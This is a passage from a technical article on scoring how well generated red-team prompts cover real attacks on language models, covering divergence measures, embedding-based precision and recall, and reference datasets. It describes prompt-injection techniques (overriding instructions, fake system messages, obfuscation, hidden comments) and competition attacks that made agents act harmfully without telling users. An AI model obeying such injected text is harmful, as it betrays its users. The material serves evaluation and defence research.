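At order 0, the Rényi divergence is $-\log Q(\text{supp } P)$, the negative logarithm of support precision. Swapping P and Q gives the negative logarithm of support recall. As the order approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL. As the order goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), so it depends only on the outcome most overrepresented in P relative to Q.

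To get a curve from these divergences, Djolonga and colleagues introduced a third distribution, R, and measured how far it was from both P and Q. The frontier consists of the choices of R that cannot be moved closer to one distribution without moving further from the other. At infinite order, the frontier of $D_\infty(R\|P)$ and $D_\infty(R\|Q)$ is the precision-recall curve on a logarithmic scale, and R is the shared component $\mu$.

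In the five-family example, R at $\lambda = 1$ is 71.4% role-play and 28.6% false claims of authority. Its largest ratio to P is 0.714/0.50 = 1.43, and its largest ratio to Q is 0.286/0.20 = 1.43. Recall and precision are the inverses of these ratios, respectively, so both are 0.70. Siry, Webster and colleagues studied the connection between these curves further in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020).

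MAUVE, a score for comparing machine-written text with human-written text, uses another of these frontiers. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare P and Q with mixtures of the two,

$$R_w = wP + (1-w)Q, \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

Every outcome that is possible under P or Q is also possible under $R_w$, so KL(P‖$R_w$) and KL(Q‖$R_w$) are always finite. With an equal mixture, they are 0.10 and 0.13 nats for red team A, and no smoothing is necessary. As $w$ varies, the points

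$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_w)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R_w)}\right)$$

form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The first coordinate falls when the red team writes unrealistic prompts, and the second falls when it misses real attacks. A MAUVE score of 1 means that P and Q are identical.

The constant $c$ sets the scale. Pillutla and colleagues recommend a value of 5 and found that changing it affected models' scores but not their ranking. For red team A, the point for an equal mixture is (0.88, 0.90) when $c$ is 1 and (0.52, 0.60) when $c$ is 5. A MAUVE score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that a red team covers 60% of real attacks.

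There is good evidence that MAUVE measures how closely ordinary text resembles human writing. Across eight combinations of language model and sampling method, its rankings correlated at 0.95 with people's judgments of which text seemed more human. But this correlation is only weak evidence that MAUVE would detect a missing family of attacks, especially a rare one.

MAUVE also gives the same score when P and Q change places. Suppose real attacks are split equally between two families. One red team uses only the first family, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Another divides half of its prompts equally between the two families, and the other half resemble no real attack, for a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Their exact MAUVE scores are identical. The full curves would show which red team missed real attacks, but MAUVE reports only the area under each curve.

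Liu and colleagues propose another summary, the frontier integral, which averages a weighted sum of the two KL costs over all mixtures:

$$\text{FI}(P,Q) = 2\int_0^1 \Big[w\,\text{KL}(P\|R_w) + (1-w)\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_w)\Big]\,dw.$$

It always lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0 when the distributions are identical. This makes it much easier to estimate than KL, but it is symmetric, so it too would give the two red teams the same score.

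### Precision-recall divergences

Each point on the precision-recall curve also corresponds to a divergence of its own. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*, worked this out so that developers could train image generators for a chosen balance of precision and recall. They started from f-divergences, a broad class that includes KL and total variation. An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1) = 0$, to the ratio of P to Q and averages the result over Q:

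$$D_f(P\|Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right).$$

With $f_\lambda(u) = \max(\lambda u, 1) - \max(\lambda, 1)$, this becomes the precision-recall divergence $D_\lambda$, and

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \min(\lambda, 1) - D_\lambda(P\|Q).$$

For red team A, $D_1$ is 0.30 and $\alpha(1)$ is 0.70, while $D_2$ is 0.10 and $\alpha(2)$ is 0.90. Reducing $D_\lambda$ raises both precision and recall at that point on the curve.

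Verine and colleagues then proved that, when P and Q have the same support, every f-divergence is a weighted sum of these precision-recall divergences. For KL,

$$\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \int \frac{D_\lambda}{\lambda^2}\,d\lambda, \qquad \text{KL}(Q\|P) = \int \frac{D_\lambda}{\lambda}\,d\lambda.$$

Low values of $\lambda$ mostly concern recall and high values mostly concern precision. The forward divergence weights $D_\lambda$ ten times as heavily as the reverse divergence at $\lambda = 0.1$ and a tenth as heavily at $\lambda = 10$, which is why it emphasizes recall. But both integrals cover the whole curve, so neither divergence measures recall or precision alone.

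The first integral also explains why smoothing has such a large effect. When $\lambda$ is below 1, $D_\lambda/\lambda$ equals $1 - \beta(\lambda)$, the amount by which recall falls short of 1. This part of the forward divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1-\beta(\lambda)}{\lambda}\,d\lambda.$$

Red team A's recall never rises above 0.80, so the numerator is at least 0.20 however small $\lambda$ is, and the integral is infinite. Smoothing makes the numerator zero below some very small value of $\lambda$. Reducing the smoothing by a factor of ten lowers that cutoff tenfold and adds 0.20 × ln 10, or 0.46 nats, to the integral.

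The choice of $\lambda$ in training clearly affected both precision and recall. With its usual training on CIFAR-10, the image generator BigGAN had a precision of 87% and a recall of 66%, as estimated from nearest neighbors. Training with $\lambda = 0.1$ changed these to 82% and 75%, and $\lambda = 20$ changed them to 90% and 22%. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain that this method depends on assumptions that don't hold for models that write text one token at a time, so a developer may not be able to use it to increase the recall of an attacker model. They found that a higher sampling temperature often reduces recall, and they propose different training losses for language models.

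### Choosing a score

Many common precision and recall scores estimate only the two ends of the curve. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, used the classifier view to show what these scores have in common. Maximum precision is the smallest share of generated prompts that a classifier must label as real if it labels every real attack correctly. Maximum recall is defined the same way, with real and generated prompts swapped. Popular scores based on nearest neighbors differ mainly in the kind of classifier they use.

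Sykes and colleagues argue that the ends are a poor basis for comparing distributions. Two bell curves of the same width have the same support even when they barely overlap, so both support scores are 1. The ends also depend on the rarest outcomes, which samples are least likely to contain.

Language models make this problem worse. Verine and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability. An attacker model would therefore have a support recall of 1 on raw text, whatever it usually writes. Some sampling methods remove unlikely tokens, which would lower support recall, but the result would depend on the cutoff as much as on what the model has learned about attacks. Support scores are more informative when evaluators group prompts into families and require a minimum number of prompts in each.

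Frequency can still matter after grouping. Suppose red team C spends 97% of its prompts on encoded requests, 1% on each of the other three real families, and none on gibberish. These are the scores for all three red teams.

| Red team | Support precision | Support recall | Overlap at $\lambda = 1$ | KL(P‖Q), 1% smoothing | KL(P‖Q), 0.1% smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
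| B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 3.07 | 3.22 |

Red team C has perfect support scores but almost no overlap with P. Whether this is a problem depends on how the developer will use the prompts. If C writes a million prompts, about 10,000 of them will be role-play, which may be plenty for finding weaknesses. Support recall is a reasonable score for this purpose. It ignores how often the red team produces each kind of attack, but still gives more weight to common real attacks than to rare ones.

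The curve is better when the red team's proportions matter, for example when a developer trains a defense on the prompts or can test only a few. A random batch of 100 prompts from C has a 37% chance of containing no role-play, although role-play makes up half of real attacks. The curve would show that C's high precision and high recall don't occur at the same point.

Developers who compare many red teams may need something shorter than a curve. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest two numbers, each the highest value along the curve of

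$$F_b = \frac{(1+b^2)\,\alpha\beta}{b^2\alpha + \beta}.$$

They use $b = 8$ to emphasize recall and $b = 1/8$ to emphasize precision. For red team A, these scores are 0.79 and 0.89, almost the same as its support scores. Sykes and colleagues object that each score depends on a single point on the curve, so the rest of the curve could change greatly without affecting it. They suggest drawing the line from the origin that halves the area under the curve, then reporting the precision and recall where that line meets the curve. For A, this gives a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.67, which reflect its overuse of role-play as well as the families it missed. They left testing how well this summary performs in practice to later work.

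A single number such as MAUVE or the frontier integral is useful for tracking successive versions of the same attacker model. If the score worsened, the developer would need the curve to find out whether the model had started missing real attacks or writing unrealistic ones.

All of these calculations also depend on the shares in P. Suppose encoded requests make up 20% of real attacks, but a company's log shows only 5% because its detector often misses them. If the other families keep the same proportions to one another, A's support recall is 0.67 instead of 0.80, even though its prompts are the same.

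## Choosing the real attacks to compare against

Nobody has a random sample of real attacks, so every recall score is measured against an incomplete reference set, P. Evaluators can take P from chat logs, scans of the web, public competitions, published benchmarks or disclosed incidents. Each source leaves out certain attackers, and the same red team can score well against one and badly against another.

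### Attacks found in use

Chat logs contain prompts that people wrote for their own reasons. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a search for jailbreaks in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, sent the prompts to a small model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer. Starting from 35 tactics that the researchers had identified by hand, GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of a tactic in these prompts, about six per prompt. The researchers grouped these uses into 5,688 clusters. New tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful material and disguising the material as humor.

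Each filter removes some real attacks. The first drops attacks that build up to a request over several turns and attacks whose wording the moderation filter didn't recognize. The second drops attacks that failed on one weak model, even if they would have worked on another. The logs are also a poor source of injections planted in emails or web pages, because they record what users typed to a chatbot.

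LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat have few tactics in common. Clustered separately, LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters of tactics and WildChat has 3,903, for a total of 6,429. Clustered together, they have 5,688, which suggests that they share only about 740. If so, a red team that reproduced every tactic in LMSYS-Chat-1M would have a recall of about 0.19 on WildChat, counting each tactic equally.

Web scans can find injections that chat logs lack. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one release of the Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers. They reviewed 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

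Many of these injections are not attacks in the usual sense. Only 13 were meant to steal data, while 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt a model's work, for example by making it produce random numbers. Evaluators have to decide whether injections from a website owner who wants to keep scrapers away belong in P. They may belong there for a company that sells a browsing agent, because the agent will encounter these pages and may fail on them.

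Google reported a similar scan in April 2026. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, and instructions meant to guide or deter AI readers. They saw few attempts at theft and few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

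Both teams began with known phrases, so neither scan would find an attack that used unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections directly override the model's task. But many of their search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the search method probably explains part of this figure. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and neither scan covered private email or documents.

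The attacks may still really be simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had evaded a phishing detector, possibly by design. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

### Attacks written for a competition

Competitions produce many more attacks than web scans do, and they record which ones worked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant by writing emails to it. An attack succeeded if the assistant read the email and then sent a specified message to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message had to include a confidential figure from another email.

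Several defenses protected the assistant, including a text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, a detector that read another model's internal activations, and a method of marking outside text so that the assistant would treat it as data. The organizers explained how each defense worked, gave feedback on every attempt, and did not penalize failure. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded completely.

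This dataset doesn't include attackers who don't know the defenses, who give up after a few tries, or who want an assistant to do something other than send an email. Abdelnabi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow goal so they could collect enough attacks on each combination of model and defense.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with a wider range of goals. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In 32 of them, a successful attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

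Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to find this out first. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote the entire largest group of nearly identical successful attacks, which contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios.

Few evaluators can use this competition as P, because most of the attacks are not public. The organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and they gave the full set to British and American government institutes. They published 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model. A company with a closed model would therefore learn little from measuring recall on the public set.

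### Comparing benchmarks with a competition

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey separate from their work on *AutoPI*, applies one set of labels to benchmarks, a competition and disclosed incidents. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts prompt injections by how an attacker constructs the text. For example, an attacker whose goal is always to make an email assistant forward some meeting notes can still change six parts of the text, and each part corresponds to a class in PIAtlas. The classes divide into 34 techniques.

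To test whether six classes were enough, Damianakis and Psounis examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. They assigned 779 to at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described other things, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text reached the model, and none required a seventh class. PIAtlas doesn't cover jailbreaks of a model that has no other instructions to override, so a red team that writes only such jailbreaks would need a different reference.

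Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack prompts. The whole collection would make a poor P because competitions supplied 94% of it, and half came from Gandalf and Mosscap, two games from the company Lakera. In Gandalf, players try to make a model reveal a secret.

The researchers used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to label part of the collection, 8,663 attack templates with the attacker's specific request removed. These were all 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The model could assign a template to several classes and quoted the words that justified each label. The researchers also classified 13 incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026.

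| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, such as an order to ignore earlier ones | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, such as a fake system message | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect, such as by encoding or translating it | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
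| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency or claimed authority | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, such as a ban on refusing | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

To check the model's labels, Damianakis labeled 300 templates without seeing those labels or the templates' sources. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. They agreed on the full set of classes for 87.3% of templates, but on the full set of techniques for only 56%. The model assigned some classes somewhat too often, such as obfuscation, which it found in 110 of the 300 templates while Damianakis found it in 100.

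Correcting for these errors lowers the LLMail-Inject figures to 63% for obfuscation and 59% for social engineering. The gap between the competition and the benchmarks is still about 59 percentage points for obfuscation, 42 for structural spoofing and 32 for social engineering. So labeling errors can't explain the gap, although one person's judgment is a limited standard for measuring them.

Individual benchmarks are narrower than the combined figures suggest. Damianakis and Psounis examined four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate agent defenses, and counted a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates belonged to that class. InjecAgent and ASB cover two classes each, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of the four contains any scenario framing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that benchmarks are limited to harms that people already recognize.

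The benchmark averages also depend on ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five forms of wording with 400 tool names. ASB contains almost no social engineering. Excluding ASB raises the share of benchmark templates with social engineering from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. Obfuscation rises only to about 9%, and structural spoofing falls to about 32%. The contrast with the competition is therefore robust for obfuscation and structural spoofing, but much less so for social engineering.

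Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who adapt to a defense favor classes that benchmarks neglect. This is plausible because obfuscation is an obvious way to get past a text classifier. But the evidence comes from one competition with one main goal and two target models, which may account for some of the difference from the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis also combined attacks on all the defenses. LLMail-Inject records which defense each submission faced, so comparing attacks on different defenses would better test whether attackers were adapting.

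The competition sample is also biased toward successful or nearly successful attacks. The researchers drew it from about half of the distinct submissions in the first phase, including every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool. Damianakis and Psounis recommend repeating the comparison on other competitions and caution that their figures describe public datasets, not how often attacks occur in the world.

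The 13 incidents look more like the benchmarks than like the competition, but there are too few of them for firm conclusions. Security researchers found and disclosed all 13, so successful attacks that criminals kept quiet are missing. Most of the incidents involve systems connected to tools. In many, the ingenious part was the delivery, such as hiding a plain instruction in a comment that human reviewers couldn't see. PIAtlas deliberately ignores delivery, so a red team could use all six classes and never test the hiding places that made these attacks work.

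### One red team, two recall scores

Suppose a matcher counts a real attack as covered if the red team uses every class found in it. A red team that uses every class except obfuscation has a recall of 0.95 against the benchmarks but only 0.31 against attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition. A second team that uses every class except scenario framing has a recall of 0.86 against the benchmarks and 0.96 against LLMail-Inject. Which team ranks higher therefore depends on the attacks chosen for comparison. With the corrected labels, the first team's recall against LLMail-Inject rises to 0.37, but the second team still ranks higher there.

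Pooling the templates would give the first team a recall of 0.65 and the second 0.91, but these scores depend on how many templates the researchers happened to label from each source. Separate scores for each source are more useful because they show that the first team's weakness matters mainly against attackers like those in LLMail-Inject.

The choice of matcher can also hide the difference. If a real attack counts as covered when it shares any class with the red team, a team that writes only plain instructions has a recall of 0.99 against both sources. Even the stricter rule counts too much as covered, because the six classes are very broad. A red team that obfuscates every prompt with one simple cipher could get credit for attacks written in any foreign language.

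These calculations give a single recall value because each red team lacks exactly one class. The table's percentages don't show which classes occur together, so they give only a range for a team that lacks two. A red team that uses neither obfuscation nor structural spoofing has recall between 0.59 and 0.65 against the benchmarks and between 0 and 0.24 against LLMail-Inject.

Evaluators also can't use the percentages as P and Q in the precision-recall formula, which requires mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The benchmark percentages add up to 191% because the average template belongs to about 1.9 classes, and the LLMail-Inject percentages add up to about 326%. Adding the smaller of the two percentages for each class would give an overlap of 1.81, but an overlap can't exceed 1. Scaling each column to add up to 100% would give an overlap no greater than 1, but it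 would count one attack that uses three classes as three separate attacks.

Evaluators can instead treat each combination of classes as one outcome, so that social engineering alone is counted separately from social engineering with obfuscation. For a clustering experiment, Damianakis and Psounis counted 41 combinations among the benchmark templates, few enough to estimate well how often the common ones occur. When they added techniques, the number rose to 631, with about seven templates per combination. The public labels are detailed enough for this calculation, but labeling errors matter more, because a mistake about any class puts the template in the wrong combination.

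### Counting attacks

Recall also depends on how much weight each attack from the chosen source gets. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, one template, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, accounted for 1,023 of the 15,387 injections and appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts (websites). A red team that reproduced only this template would have a recall of 0.07 if each injection counted equally and 0.50 if each host did. Another template, a request for a story, accounted for 1,463 injections but appeared on only two hosts.

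Khodayari and colleagues argue that counting hosts makes more sense when a site's operator planted the text, because one decision can affect thousands of pages. Counting pages is useful when many people contribute to the same site, such as a job board. For a browsing agent, the ideal weight would be how often the agent visits each page, which neither count measures.

Removing duplicates also changes the weights. Datasets from TaskTracker, a project on detecting injections, made up 37% of the records in the PIAtlas collection before Damianakis and Psounis removed duplicates, and 1% afterwards. Removing them was sensible because repeated rows in a research dataset don't show how often attackers use a prompt. But in a company's logs, repeated prompts may show that many people are using the same jailbreak, and removing them would discard the frequencies that P is supposed to contain.

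In a competition, the number of attempts mainly reflects effort. Teams in LLMail-Inject that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the text classifiers and 506 to get past the language model judge. A P that weights every attempt equally would give failed attacks on the judge a lot of influence. Abdelnabi and colleagues handled a similar problem when measuring success by counting each team at most once per challenge. Evaluators could likewise give each team equal weight in P, which would also stop one prolific team from dominating the reference.

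Evaluators could include only successful attacks, but they would have to define success. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, about 41,000 submissions made the assistant call its email tool, but a detector caught about 34,000 of them. If success means triggering the tool call, most of P will be attacks that existing defenses stop. If it means completing the whole attack undetected, P shrinks to about 3,000 submissions. The smaller set is better for finding current weaknesses, while the larger one is better for a developer who may later remove or replace a defense.

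A reference set of every attempt will contain some competition entries that are not attacks and many attacks that are poor. But it is the right set if the developer wants to know what people will send. It also keeps attacks that fail today but may work on the next model.

Weighting attacks by severity can change recall even more than weighting them by frequency. Suppose a red team covers everything in the web scan except the 13 attempts to steal data. Its recall is 0.999 if each injection counts equally, but 0.54 if each attempted theft counts 1,000 times as much as any other injection. The factor of 1,000 is a judgment about harm, so anyone who reports a severity-weighted score should also report the weights and the unweighted score.

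### Target and period

Attackers write for a particular target. In LLMail-Inject, direct instructions worked on Microsoft's Phi-3 model, but attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had to look like part of the assistant's task. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful strategies differed among tool-using, coding and computer-use agents. High recall against attacks on an email assistant is therefore weak evidence that the generated prompts cover attacks on a coding agent.

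Successful attacks on one model may also be irrelevant to another. Dziemian and colleagues tested a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Most of the selection came from less resistant models, so a developer with a highly resistant model would learn more from recall on the 44 than on the full selection, although the estimate would be much less precise.

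P also changes over time, partly because defenders respond to it. Before the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organizers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them. When they later ran the original text classifier on every attack that had made the assistant call its tool, it detected 60% of those from the first phase and 42% of those from the second. Other defenses also changed between the phases, so the blocklist may not be the main cause of the drop. But a red team whose prompts matched the first phase perfectly could still have missed many of the attacks in the second.

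Repeated competitions let evaluators measure this change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the latest in August 2026. An evaluator with access to the data could compute a red team's recall against each round and see how quickly it falls. But the organizers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, so some of the decline would come from the change in targets. Keeping a few scenarios and one older model in every round would help separate the two effects.

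## Estimating precision and recall from embedded prompts

Sorting attacks into families takes a lot of labeling, and people can disagree about the labels. An evaluator can avoid this by embedding every prompt and counting a generated prompt as realistic if its embedding is close enough to that of a real attack. The calculation is quick and needs no list of attack types. However, the scores depend on several settings and on whether the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings) groups prompts by technique or by wording.

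### Balls around each prompt

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, proposed the standard method, originally for images. Suppose an evaluator has $N$ real attacks, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and $M$ generated prompts, $y_1, \dots, y_M$, and embeds them all with the same encoder. The evaluator draws a ball around each real attack, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the other real attacks. Together, these balls approximate the region where real attacks lie. Precision is the share of generated prompts that fall inside at least one of them. For recall, the evaluator draws balls around the generated prompts instead, each reaching its $k$-th nearest generated neighbor, and counts the share of real attacks that fall inside. If $B_k$ is the ball around a point,

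$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[y_j \in \bigcup_i B_k(x_i)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B_k(y_j)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. These are estimates of support precision and support recall, the two ends of the precision-recall curve.

The balls are small where prompts are crowded and large where they are sparse. This makes sense for rare attacks, but one isolated prompt can have a very large ball. For example, suppose a toy encoder places every prompt on a line, and $k$ is 1. Two real attacks use role-play and lie at 0.5 and 1.5. Six others hide instructions in documents and lie at 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. A red team writes three role-play prompts, at 0, 1 and 2. Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbor, so together their balls cover −1 to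 3 and contain only the two role-play attacks. Recall is correctly estimated as 2/8, or 0.25.

The red team then adds a string of nonsense, which the encoder places at 20. Its nearest generated neighbor is at 2, so its ball has a radius of 18 and stretches from 2 to 38. All six document attacks lie inside this ball, so recall rises to 1, although the red team has still not hidden an instruction in a document.

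Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements, density and coverage, partly to reduce the influence of outliers. Both use only the balls around real attacks. Density counts how many of these balls each generated prompt falls into, while coverage is the share of real attacks whose ball contains at least one generated prompt:

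$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B_k(x_i)\big], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } y_j \in B_k(x_i)\big].$$

Coverage in this sense is another estimator of recall. It differs from category coverage, which counts entries on a list of attack types. These are the four scores for the toy example.

| Score | Three role-play prompts | With the nonsense string |
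|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Density | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The nonsense string correctly adds nothing to coverage because it lies outside every real attack's ball. Density is less helpful, since it can exceed 1 and here is exactly 1 even though one prompt in four is nonsense. The role-play prompt at 1 falls into two balls, which makes up for the nonsense string falling into none.

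### Neighbors, sample size and dimension

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) applied the nearest-neighbor method to language models and found that precision and recall both approach 1 as $k$ grows. At the largest possible $k$, the ball around each prompt reaches the most distant prompt in its own set. Evaluators usually choose a $k$ of about 5, but that choice is arbitrary, and a score reported without its $k$ is hard to interpret.

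Duplicate prompts are a problem when $k$ is small. If a prompt appears more than $k$ times in a set, each copy has $k$ neighbors at distance zero, so its ball shrinks to a point and can match only an identical embedding. Attackers trained for success often produce duplicates, so evaluators should remove them before drawing the balls. If P is supposed to reflect how often attackers use each prompt, evaluators can restore the original frequencies when they count the real attacks inside the balls.

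A larger sample also shrinks the balls, because each prompt has closer neighbors. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision and recall leveled off at about 3,000 texts per set, but a stable score can still be wrong. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) compared two sets of 10,000 points from the same 32-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, with $k$ set to 5. All the scores should have been 1, but precision was 0.77 and recall 0.78, while density and coverage were both 0.96. On data like this, a red team whose prompts had the same distribution as real attacks would appear to miss more than a fifth of them.

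The effect of sample size on coverage has a simple formula. It follows from a result proved by Salvy and colleagues that, when P and Q are identical, expected coverage is approximately

$$1 - \left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^k.$$

With equal samples, expected coverage is 0.97 when $k$ is 5 and only 0.5 when $k$ is 1. The formula also works when part of Q is junk that falls outside every ball, if $M$ counts only the other prompts. Suppose a red team writes ten times as many prompts as there are real attacks, and nine in ten are junk. When $k$ is 5, its expected coverage is 0.97, the same as for a red team that writes a tenth as many prompts, all realistic. Scoring them equally is reasonable if the developer can run every prompt, but a fair comparison requires the same number of prompts from each red team.

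Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) showed that in spaces with this many dimensions, two generators whose outputs lie equally far from the real data can have very different precision and recall.

To see why, suppose real attacks lie on a sphere of radius 1, and generated prompts lie on a sphere of radius $s$ with the same center. In a space with very many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras, two real attacks are therefore about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, two generated prompts are about $s\sqrt{2}$ apart, and a real attack and a generated prompt are about $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ apart.

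| $s$ | Distance from real to generated | Radius of real balls | Radius of generated balls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0 | 1 |

The inner sphere has perfect precision and the outer one has perfect recall, even though the spheres never touch and both metrics should be 0 in both rows. A red team whose prompts are slightly more spread out than real attacks could therefore appear to cover all of them without matching any. How close real embeddings come to this extreme depends on the encoder.

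Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed propose fixing recall by taking the smaller of recall and coverage. This gives the correct answer of 0 for both spheres, and 0.25 for the toy example with the nonsense string. But a score that solves this problem can still fail in other ways.

### Sanity checks

Researchers had usually tested each new score on the few problems it was meant to solve. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) collected these problems, added new ones, and tested six pairs of scores on all of them, including precision and recall, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's symmetric versions of those two, and density and coverage.

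The researchers ran 15 checks on artificial data for which they knew roughly what the scores should be. Five compared two bell-shaped distributions that differed in one respect, such as their mean or spread. Four tested what happened when a generator merged, dropped or invented clusters. Two varied the sample size, two used awkward shapes such as a sphere inside a ring, and two tested problems typical of tables of numbers. The researchers turned these checks into 30 pass-or-fail criteria for each score. Fourteen tested whether the score generally behaved correctly, 13 whether it came close to 0 or 1 when it should, and three whether it was stable when the sample size or the units changed.

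Every score failed many of the criteria. Density did best, passing 18 of 30, while precision passed 11. Among the recall scores, coverage passed 13, and ordinary recall and Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed's symmetric recall each passed 9. Symmetric recall was the only recall score to pass the sphere check, but it failed several basic checks.

All 12 scores failed two tests that matter for red-teaming. In the first, which concerned sample size, the researchers compared two cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, so the scores should have been about 0.2. None came close, and all kept changing as both samples grew together beyond 1,000 points. The second test used two distributions that were completely separate in one dimension but identical in many others. Most of the scores use ordinary distance, which adds up the differences in all dimensions, so differences in the other dimensions hid the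 one that mattered. A difference in attack technique could be hidden in the same way if topic, length and style account for most of the distance between two prompts.

The results were better for missing clusters. The tests used real data with ten clusters and removed nine of them from the generated data, either one at a time or by gradually shrinking all nine together. Coverage passed both versions. Recall generally behaved correctly when clusters disappeared one at a time but not when they shrank together. Coverage is therefore the safer of the two for finding neglected families of attack.

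Räisä and colleagues conclude that the scores can at best show which of several generators is better, not whether any of them is good in absolute terms. Their tests use simple shapes such as cubes and spheres, but they argue that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data, where several problems may occur together. Even without the two checks designed for tables, which are the least relevant to prompts, coverage passes 11 of 26 criteria and recall passes 7. These results are strong evidence against taking a recall of 0.8 at face value, but they give little indication of how large the error would be for a particular set of attacks. An evaluator can find that out only by testing the score on that set.

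### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

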